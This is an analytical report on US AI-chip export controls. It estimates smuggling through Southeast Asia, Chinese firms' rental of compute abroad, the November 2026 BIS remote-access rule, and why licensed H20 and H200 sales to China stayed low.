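False declarations can also make two countries' records disagree. In October 2026 Malaysian customs found 30 servers with AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as electronic components and was about to send them to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. If they had reached China and been declared correctly there, they would have appeared as servers in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. Exporters have had more reason to lie since July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips to leave the country. But if smugglers declare the servers falsely in both countries, they appear in neither country's server figures, so a small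 gap would not prove that smuggling is small.

The mismatch with Taiwan does not show whether a server was shipped legally, so Nanos and colleagues also look at the price per machine. Servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, more than servers sent to the United States. Only AI servers cost that much, so the price is better evidence than the mismatch, although an average cannot show how many machines were restricted.

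Malaysia's chip imports are an unreliable guide to smuggling. The country imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some of these chips may have been on their way to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and the AI Diffusion Rule gave buyers a reason to import chips before May. About half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers, by an industry estimate in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and the chips those customers use can stay in Malaysia. The monthly data are also inconsistent. TrendForce puts Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive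 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion, though both cite the same Taiwanese agency.

Comparing imports with data-centre capacity is more informative. Grunewald calculates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of capacity. They reportedly went to a company in Thailand, and the whole country has only a few hundred megawatts. One little-known firm is unlikely to have been using so much of it. Malaysia's trade ministry began a similar check in November 2026, asking customs whether imported chips had left the country again.

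Records of individual shipments show far fewer smuggled chips. The $13.4 million of diverted chips that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia would be only about 540 H100s at $25,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that C4ADS counted only shipments whose records explicitly named a restricted chip. This method misses shipments when smugglers leave the model number off the paperwork.

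### Estimates for 2026

Nobody has published a simulation for 2026 comparable to those for earlier years. Before the year began, the Institute for Progress assumed for its scenarios that smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The institute did not measure smuggling. The chips would be equivalent to 276,000 H100e if they were all H200s, or about 700,000 H100e if they were all B300s.

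Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of relevant server trade in 2026, or about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. Some of these may be legal, because the US government licensed H200 sales that year and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China. Subtracting those leaves 180,000, which is below the institute's assumption but of the same order of magnitude. The customs figures may still include ordinary servers and omit chips that smugglers declared as something else.

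SemiAnalysis has also made a much larger claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China over the years. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, counting only the electricity the chips themselves use. That would be between 2.1 million and 3.8 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes the rest of the server and the cooling, there would be at most about 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100e, at the ratio of chips to power in the Supermicro case.

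Even this lower figure is above the top of Epoch AI's interval, but it also covers most of another year. If Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is right, smugglers would have had to bring in more than 1.4 million H100e in 2026 to reach the lower figure, about three times as many as in 2025. That would be surprising in a year with so many prosecutions, although the higher grey-market price gave traders a strong incentive. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers and has not published the number or models of the chips, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

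Trade data for the coming months may help identify the main route by which servers reach China. After Washington's new licence rule of November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If most servers came through those countries, China's recorded imports of expensive servers should fall sharply once traders have sold their existing stock. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States, in which case the pause would have much less effect.

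## Renting chips abroad instead of importing them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully import Nvidia's best chips could usually rent the same chips in Malaysia, Japan or another country. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100 equivalents through such rentals, more than they had obtained through lawful imports, smuggling or domestic production. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying chips for a large rental of this kind outside the United States has needed a licence.

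### How a ban on China raises demand in Malaysia

A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips abroad by sending its program and data to a data centre over the internet and getting the finished model back. If the US government stops Nvidia from shipping chips to Shanghai, a data-centre company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can buy them and rent them to the same customer. Nvidia still makes a sale, so part of the demand moves to Malaysia instead of disappearing.

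Chinese companies can also rent better chips than they may import. King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, while a customer could rent any number of chips abroad, including Blackwells.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8.5% in fiscal year 2024 to 18% in 2025, but Nvidia assigns revenue to the country it bills, so this does not show where the chips went. Investment in the Malaysian state of Johor is more informative, because data centres stay where they are built. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance invested more than $25 billion there in about 18 months, according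 to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

Johor's data-centre industry would have grown even without the export controls. Johor has cheap electricity and good connections to submarine cables, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, and American cloud companies serve many non-Chinese customers there. But if Chinese customers use roughly half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, as an industry estimate suggests, they account for a large part of the boom.

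### Dedicated clusters and ordinary cloud rental

Some cloud companies set up a cluster mainly for one Chinese customer, which commits to renting it for years. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time.

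The Tencent deal works out at $80,000 per chip. In October 2026, dealers were asking about $375,000 per chip for smuggled Blackwells, assuming eight chips per server. The buyer of a smuggled server keeps the machine, but must also house, power and repair it. Renting looks much cheaper, even allowing for the difference in dates and chip models. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* cites an earlier Financial Times report that Chinese AI groups were renting American chips through intermediaries for less than one might expect.

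A company can also rent ordinary cloud capacity alongside other customers, either from a large American provider or from a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, but could not find out how many neoclouds agreed. These rentals are smaller and harder to trace than a dedicated cluster, which needs a building, a large power supply and usually a public contract.

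### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A reader commented on its article that latency should not be a barrier, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

Distance is only a minor obstacle to training a model on chips rented abroad. The chips need to be close together because they constantly exchange results during training, but the engineers who run the job can be far away. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel the roughly 4,000 kilometres from Johor to Shanghai through optical fibre. That delay would be a serious problem for a run split between the two cities, but it hardly matters for one that takes place entirely in Johor and lasts for weeks. Moving the data is also manageable. A training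 set of 15 trillion word fragments, at four bytes each, is 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 hours.

Distance does not seem to stop Chinese companies from training models on chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Wong writes in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that in June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry was examining reports that a Chinese company had trained models on servers there. Tencent expected the November 2026 rule to slow the training of its next model, which suggests that it can train on rented chips.

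Distance also matters little for inference. If a chip takes 21 milliseconds to generate each word fragment, as in the earlier H200 example, an answer of 500 fragments takes more than ten seconds. Sending the question to Johor and the answer back adds about 0.04 seconds.

Data rules could matter more, because a company can send public web text abroad to train a model but may have to keep its Chinese users' messages in China. The company would then have reason to train models and serve foreign users on rented chips, and to serve Chinese users on chips at home. If so, rented chips are a poor substitute for the H20, which Chinese companies bought mainly for inference, and a better substitute for the H200 or a Blackwell chip.

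Even with a seven-year contract, the customer also risks losing access if Washington changes the rules.

### Two estimates of rented compute

ChinaTalk calculated its figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, as it did for smuggling. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, which is narrow where the number of chips is public, as for the company INF Tech, and wide for others, especially a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported rentals. The median estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

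The rental figure is the weakest of ChinaTalk's four. Renting was generally lawful, so prosecutors had no reason to investigate it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none gave an answer.

The published range for the rented total probably understates the uncertainty. ChinaTalk calls this total "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of the range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate.

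King set an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the capacity that American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers lowers the estimate to about 9 million available for rent. Chinese companies cannot have rented more than that, but the figure also includes everything that other customers rent.

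The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of specific Chinese rentals. King thinks the true number is probably close to this if those reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher, and much of the gap may exist because it allows for unreported rentals. If King is right, few rentals have gone unreported, which is hard to believe because cloud companies do not disclose them. The lower bound could still be too high if the reports include clusters that were not yet running.

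ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese companies rented 36% of their computing power. Replacing ChinaTalk's rental figure with King's 670,000 lowers the share to 27%. In October 2026, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that the share would be 24% at the end of the year and 31% a year later, with three quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News.

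Electricity use provides a rough check on ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e. If three quarters of that computing power were in Southeast Asia, it would need about 550 megawatts, at the ratio of computing power to electricity in the Supermicro case. Chinese customers use about 700 megawatts of Malaysia's capacity by the industry estimate, partly for ordinary servers, and they also rent in neighbouring countries. ChinaTalk's figure is therefore possible, but a much larger one would be hard to reconcile with these estimates.

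ChinaTalk's second, needs-based estimate matches the first at 2.8 million H100e in total, but this match is almost no evidence of how much compute is rented. The second estimate assumes that companies use 20% of their chips at any time, which leaves about 980,000 H100e of rented compute after subtracting the other three routes. If they use 25%, only about 420,000 remains, and at 30% almost nothing does.

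### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) issued the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its controls on shipments. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 19 November.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit corresponds to:

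12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,840 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The figures for the newer chips come from the National Law Review. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the limit.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive at a data centre and treats data centres that share work over a network as one. So an operator can't avoid the rule by putting 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a Chinese company also can't avoid it by asking a foreign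 partner to rent the chips and train a model on its behalf.

Suppliers must obtain their data centre customers' checks on who owns the tenants. If a data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. BIS reviews applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue.

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face restrictions on future exports. BIS does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to assume that it includes anything above 12 million TPP.

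The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance could use this exemption to rent chips for ranking videos on TikTok, but not for a chatbot.

BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except when the buyer is approved. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for even one restricted server, while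 Microsoft can keep expanding in Johor under the exemption. Microsoft is still subject to the 12 million TPP limit on what it rents to Chinese companies there.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing power need not receive any of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover such a service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that even after the October 2022 controls, restricting Chinese access to cloud services did not appear feasible under existing rules.

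BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over cloud access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes the request as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

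BIS tries to avoid the problem by attaching the licence to the chips instead of the service. This approach is fairly convincing for new shipments, because the chips cross a border and BIS already restricts exports by intended use. It is less convincing for chips already in a data centre, because if the owner takes on a large Chinese tenant, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country even though no chip has moved.

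BIS also claims that some existing arrangements have been illegal since 2023. Its rule that year required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says this includes any data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, and it has invited violators to report themselves. This interpretation would put dedicated clusters at far greater risk than ordinary cloud rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

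Data-centre companies may comply without waiting for a court ruling. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has much to lose from a ban on future exports, even if it believes that renting out its current chips is legal.

### What happens to the lost capacity

The rule could change under Chinese pressure. The day after its release, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but named no specific step, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. In August 2026 Beijing had answered other American restrictions by tightening drone exports and banning dealings with seven American organisations (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). Such measures don't replace rented chips, so they would help Chinese companies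 only if Washington relaxed the rule in exchange, as it relaxed restrictions on the H20 when rare earths were at stake.

If the rule stays, Chinese companies may train fewer or smaller models. The owners of the chips they were renting abroad will look for other customers. A Japanese provider with 15,000 B200s could probably find some while computing power is scarce. Johor's data centres would find it harder, because many of them would lose Chinese customers at the same time.

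Some Chinese companies may rent chips in the United States, since those chips have not been exported and the National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover them. They could also spread their work over many small, unconnected data centres, though matching Tencent's Japanese deal would take 45 of them. Spreading the work could be practical for inference, because each site can answer different users, but not for a large training run, because the chips must work together.

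Smugglers could not quickly replace all the rented capacity. ChinaTalk's estimate of that capacity, 1.03 million H100e, is about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. To replace a third of it within a year, they would have to bring in 342,000 H100e on top of the existing trade, which Epoch AI puts at 480,000 in 2025. But data centre operators that have lost their tenants may be tempted to sell their servers to traders, and grey-market prices were already high before the rule. The licence requirement for five countries makes such sales illegal where most of the rented chips seem to be, though it will prevent them only if someone checks that the servers are still there.

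Chinese chip production would take longer to adjust. Replacing all the rented compute would require about 1.35 million Ascend 910C chips at their rated speed, but Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025. Because factory capacity and memory already limit Huawei's output, more customers would mainly encourage investment in later production.

Suppose the rule removes 500,000 H100e of rented compute. If Chinese companies replace 100,000 by renting in the United States or at small sites, 100,000 with smuggled chips and 50,000 with more domestic chips, they lose a net 250,000, half of what BIS cut off. The loss would be greater in the first year, before new smuggling routes and factories were ready, and greater for training than for inference.

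## Two relaxations tested: the H20 and the H200

Washington has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip it had blocked, the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in December 2025. Both times Nvidia sold far fewer chips than orders had suggested. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, but only about 40,000 seem to have reached mainland China by the autumn of 2026. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which had restricted imports of both chips.

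### The H20 after July 2025

The Trump administration agreed in July 2025 to license H20 sales to China, three months after it had stopped them. The next month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it licensed for China. Nvidia would have kept about $10,200 of an H20's $12,000 price, so it still had a strong reason to sell.

Beijing began to discourage purchases almost immediately. In July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip, shut it down or spy on its user. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary, the CSET student analysts Wang and Delach report that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran a commentary in August asking how China could trust Nvidia without convincing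 proof.

Nvidia sold only about 4,000 H20s in the quarter after the reversal. It had stock it could not sell and stopped making the chip.

Washington had also allowed H20 sales in early 2025, when Chinese companies ordered far more than Nvidia delivered. After July, stockpiles and hopes for the better B30A may have reduced sales somewhat, but the main difference was Beijing's opposition.

The ban probably made the H20 less attractive. It affected companies that had built their systems around the chip, and they had no assurance that Washington would keep allowing sales. In December 2025 the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged. If buyers think this way, banning a chip and then reversing the ban leaves demand lower than never banning it.

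### The terms for the H200

President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. On 13 January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and other chips of that class, if the exporter met certain conditions.

| Term | What it requires |
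|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| American supply | The exports must not leave American customers short of chips or use production capacity they need |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau of no more than 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States |
| Buyer checks | The exporter and the customer must screen who will use the chips |
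| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States must verify each product's performance |
| Tariff | 25% on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives the performance limits. The law firm Finnegan lists the supply, volume, screening and testing conditions that exporters must certify they meet.

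The tariff is separate from the BIS rule. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, explains that Trump imposed it by proclamation on advanced chips that enter the United States but are meant for customers elsewhere. Chips going from Taiwan to China would not normally pass through the United States, but the testing requirement brings them there, so the government can charge the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and an import tariff avoids that objection.

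Chinese buyers reportedly pay $27,000 per chip, and the tariff on a chip declared at that value is $6,750. Nvidia could absorb the tariff and keep $20,250, or pass it on and charge $33,750. The higher price would be near the top of the $30,000 to $34,000 range that the Institute for Progress found in American online shops, but far below what Chinese grey-market sellers were asking by October 2026. The tariff therefore probably deterred few buyers.

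The supply condition could have blocked nearly all sales if BIS had applied it strictly. The institute argues that an export takes a chip away from the American market if even one American customer would have bought it at the price offered to China. American companies were still using all the H200s they had, though they were buying few new ones. BIS evidently applied a less demanding test, because it later approved hundreds of thousands of chips.

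The volume cap mattered more. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in total and assumed that 85% of them had gone to American customers. The most that Nvidia could sell to China was therefore:

2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

Large American buyers had moved on to newer chips in early 2025, so this number would hardly grow. It was also a one-time allowance. At $27,000 per chip, it was worth about $23 billion, less than half of Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year for the Chinese market. Even if Beijing had let in every chip, the licence could not have covered the orders for 2026, and it would have left almost nothing for later years.

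### From order to delivery

Washington was itself slow to approve sales in the first few months. In early February 2026 the State Department was holding up licences while it pushed for tighter rules, according to Wang and Delach. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reported that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China and blamed delays at BIS, which had lost many of its licensing staff. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

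Many buyers had licences by May, so American delays cannot explain the lack of deliveries that month. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in mid-May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, either from Nvidia or through approved distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Nvidia had not delivered any. One source said the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

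Companies applied to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The applications may overstate demand for the same reason that orders do.

The approved total includes many AMD chips. BIS cleared Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and cleared AMD to sell about 75,000 each to a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The ride-hailing company DiDi received approval for 75,000 AMD chips and 24,780 Nvidia chips. AMD's approvals for ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi alone total about 225,000 chips.

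AMD may not have been able to use all of those approvals. CNAS calculated that adding the MI325X to the H200 would raise the computing power China could buy under the cap to nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, leaving fewer than 50,000 for AMD. Either AMD had sold many more of its chips in the United States than CNAS assumed, or the cap would have stopped it from shipping most of what BIS had approved.

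Beijing set its own limits and tightened them during the year. Wang and Delach report that early in 2026 it authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that the companies did not buy them. In July The Information reported that officials were offering companies limited quantities for training and that the total might be below 200,000, according to CNA. Kessler told Congress that month that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

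H200 chips began to arrive in China in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. He puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 reported in May. By the autumn, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

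| Stage | Chips | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reported in December 2025 | Over 2 million | H200 |
| American licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD |
| American approvals in the same months | 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD |
| Beijing's permission, early 2026 | 400,000 | H200, three companies |
| Beijing's permission, July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | H200, all companies |
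| Arrivals in mainland China by autumn 2026 | About 40,000 | H200, Grunewald's estimate |

Legal deliveries cannot exceed the lowest of three limits:

legal deliveries ≤ the smallest of (orders, American licences, Chinese import permits)

Loosening American licences increases sales only while those licences are the lowest limit on imports. If BIS had doubled its approvals in July 2026, Chinese companies could still have imported no more than the 200,000 or so H200s that Beijing allowed. If Beijing had dropped its limit instead, they could have imported up to 850,000, the American cap.

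The limits may also affect one another. The source who described Beijing's guidance in May said a change on the American side had partly caused it, though what had changed was unclear. Beijing might admit more chips if Washington offered a better model or easier terms.

### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November 2026, CNA reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its latest quarter (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*), which ended on 25 October (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20, H100 and H200.

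These figures are hard to reconcile. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip:

600,000 × $27,000 = $16.2 billion

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. The number of H200s sold may be below 89,000. Financial Express notes that the revenue covers every licensed Hopper product and that Nvidia gave no separate figure for the H200.

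Sales in earlier quarters cannot account for the difference. Nvidia had delivered nothing by mid-May, and on 14 July Kessler described exports as minimal. For earlier sales to explain the difference, Nvidia would have had to sell about half a million chips, worth almost $14 billion, in the less than two weeks that remained of the previous quarter. Sales after 25 October are no more likely to explain it, since Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper products.

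The figures would be consistent if Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia would not count chips as sold if it had moved them to Hong Kong but not handed them over. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 89,000 it may have sold leaves 611,000, very close to the number in Hong Kong. This could be a coincidence, because all these numbers are rough and Nvidia was also asking TSMC for more chips.

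The tariff is one problem with this explanation. If the 600,000 chips had passed through the United States as the terms required, Nvidia or its customers would have owed about $4 billion in tariffs before anyone could use them. They would have owed less if the declared value was below the sale price, but still a large sum for chips that Beijing might never admit. Official figures for tariff receipts on these chips would help settle the question, because the 89,000 chips in Nvidia's revenue would have produced only about $600 million.

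The licences barely cover a stock of this size. Subtracting the 225,000 or so AMD chips from BIS's approvals leaves at most 655,000 for Nvidia by May. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and 40,000 on the mainland total 640,000, so Nvidia would have shipped almost everything it was allowed to. It may also have received later licences, since *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes a growing group of approved buyers in July. But Nvidia called its shipments under the programme "limited", according to *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (Inquisitr, 2026).

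Public information is not enough to reconcile the two figures. The revenue figure is more reliable, because Nvidia reported it to investors, while the figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people. The revenue also fits the known deliveries better, since sales of 89,000 chips would cover the roughly 40,000 that reached the mainland and leave about 49,000 in Hong Kong or in data centres elsewhere. The stock in Hong Kong may therefore be much smaller than reported, or it may consist mostly of chips that nobody has yet paid for.

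### Why Beijing limits imports

Chinese commentators most often argue that imported chips would take customers from domestic manufacturers. Huawei and its rivals need large orders to pay for new designs, and they need users who report faults and write software for their chips. The *Economic Daily* said that Chinese chips were no longer just an emergency substitute and were already on official procurement lists. Beijing supports the industry with subsidies of up to $70 billion, according to Wang and Delach.

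Software makes the choice harder to reverse. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software tools, so a company that switches to Huawei has to adapt its programs to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. The more programs it has written for CUDA, the more work the switch takes. In July 2025, *People's Daily* published an interview warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers.

Huang and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the same point in support of the sales, arguing that selling China older chips would earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American software. This argument helped persuade Washington to allow the sales. It also gave Beijing a reason to refuse them, because commentators in China noticed it and described the H200 offer as an attempt to profit from old technology while making China dependent again.

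The H20 ban added a concern about supply. That concern is hard to dismiss because American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since then.

Industrial policy explains the pattern of restrictions better than the security fears that also appear in official statements. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, they would have reason to keep them out of government systems and critical infrastructure, and perhaps out of the country altogether. Instead they let internet companies import some H200s to train models and told them to use Chinese chips for inference. Chinese chips are more competitive in inference than in training, so reserving inference for them creates demand with less delay to the training of new models.

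Beijing may also be holding back purchases as a bargaining tactic. If Chinese companies had rushed to buy the H200, American negotiators could have presented the chip as a valuable concession and asked for something in return. Beijing could refuse the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's best, to press for better chips or fewer restrictions elsewhere. The evidence for this motive is indirect. In January 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning described American chip restrictions as part of a coercive technology policy, but that does not show why officials limited imports of a chip that Washington had decided to allow.

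Other Chinese commentators argued for buying the chips. They said that China had plenty of AI engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power, which slowed training and limited how many people could use the models. The *Securities Times*, a state-owned financial newspaper, reported that the H100 and H200 were still better suited to heavy training work. Even the *People's Daily* interview included an admission that the Nvidia chip available to China could not meet the needs of trillion-parameter models. Wang and Delach identify this chip as the H200, but the interview dates from July 2025, so it must have been the H20.

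Beijing's policy was a compromise between these positions. Its requirement that companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland still let them train models on the chips in foreign data centres, while leaving most of the domestic market to Chinese manufacturers. Washington's remote-access rule of November 2026 has since made that arrangement much harder.

### What the companies wanted

The large orders and high grey-market prices suggest that companies would have bought far more H200s if Beijing had let them. When Washington restricted remote access in November 2026, Martin Lau of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent would have had less reason to worry if Chinese chips had been an adequate replacement.

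Chinese companies and their government have different reasons to value the chips. If ByteDance buys a Huawei chip instead of an H200, ByteDance has to train more slowly and rewrite its software. Huawei and its suppliers receive much of the benefit, which may take years to appear. ByteDance would therefore buy more H200s than Beijing would like, even if both agreed on how good the chips were.

Some companies have interests on both sides. Alibaba wanted H200s for its AI research, but it also designs chips, and it introduced the Zhenwu 810E, for training and inference, while Nvidia was waiting for American licences. If Beijing reserves more of the market for domestic chips, Alibaba's chip business gains customers, but its AI researchers lose access to better hardware.

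Nvidia needs an American licence to sell a restricted chip to China legally, but even with licences, sales of both the H20 and the H200 stayed low once Beijing objected. This happened even though the two chips differ greatly in training performance and demand for the H200 was much stronger. Order books and surveys of companies are therefore poor predictors of how looser licensing will affect sales.

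Two cases are too few to say how Beijing would treat every chip. The H20 and H200 were older or deliberately weakened models, so Chinese officials gave up relatively little by refusing them. A Blackwell chip would be harder to refuse because Chinese manufacturers are further from matching it, but it would also threaten them more. Beijing rejected the H20 and later admitted some H200s for training, which suggests that it might admit more chips of a better model, but Washington has never licensed Blackwell sales to China.

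### The end of H200 shipments

Kress announced on 17 November 2026 that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

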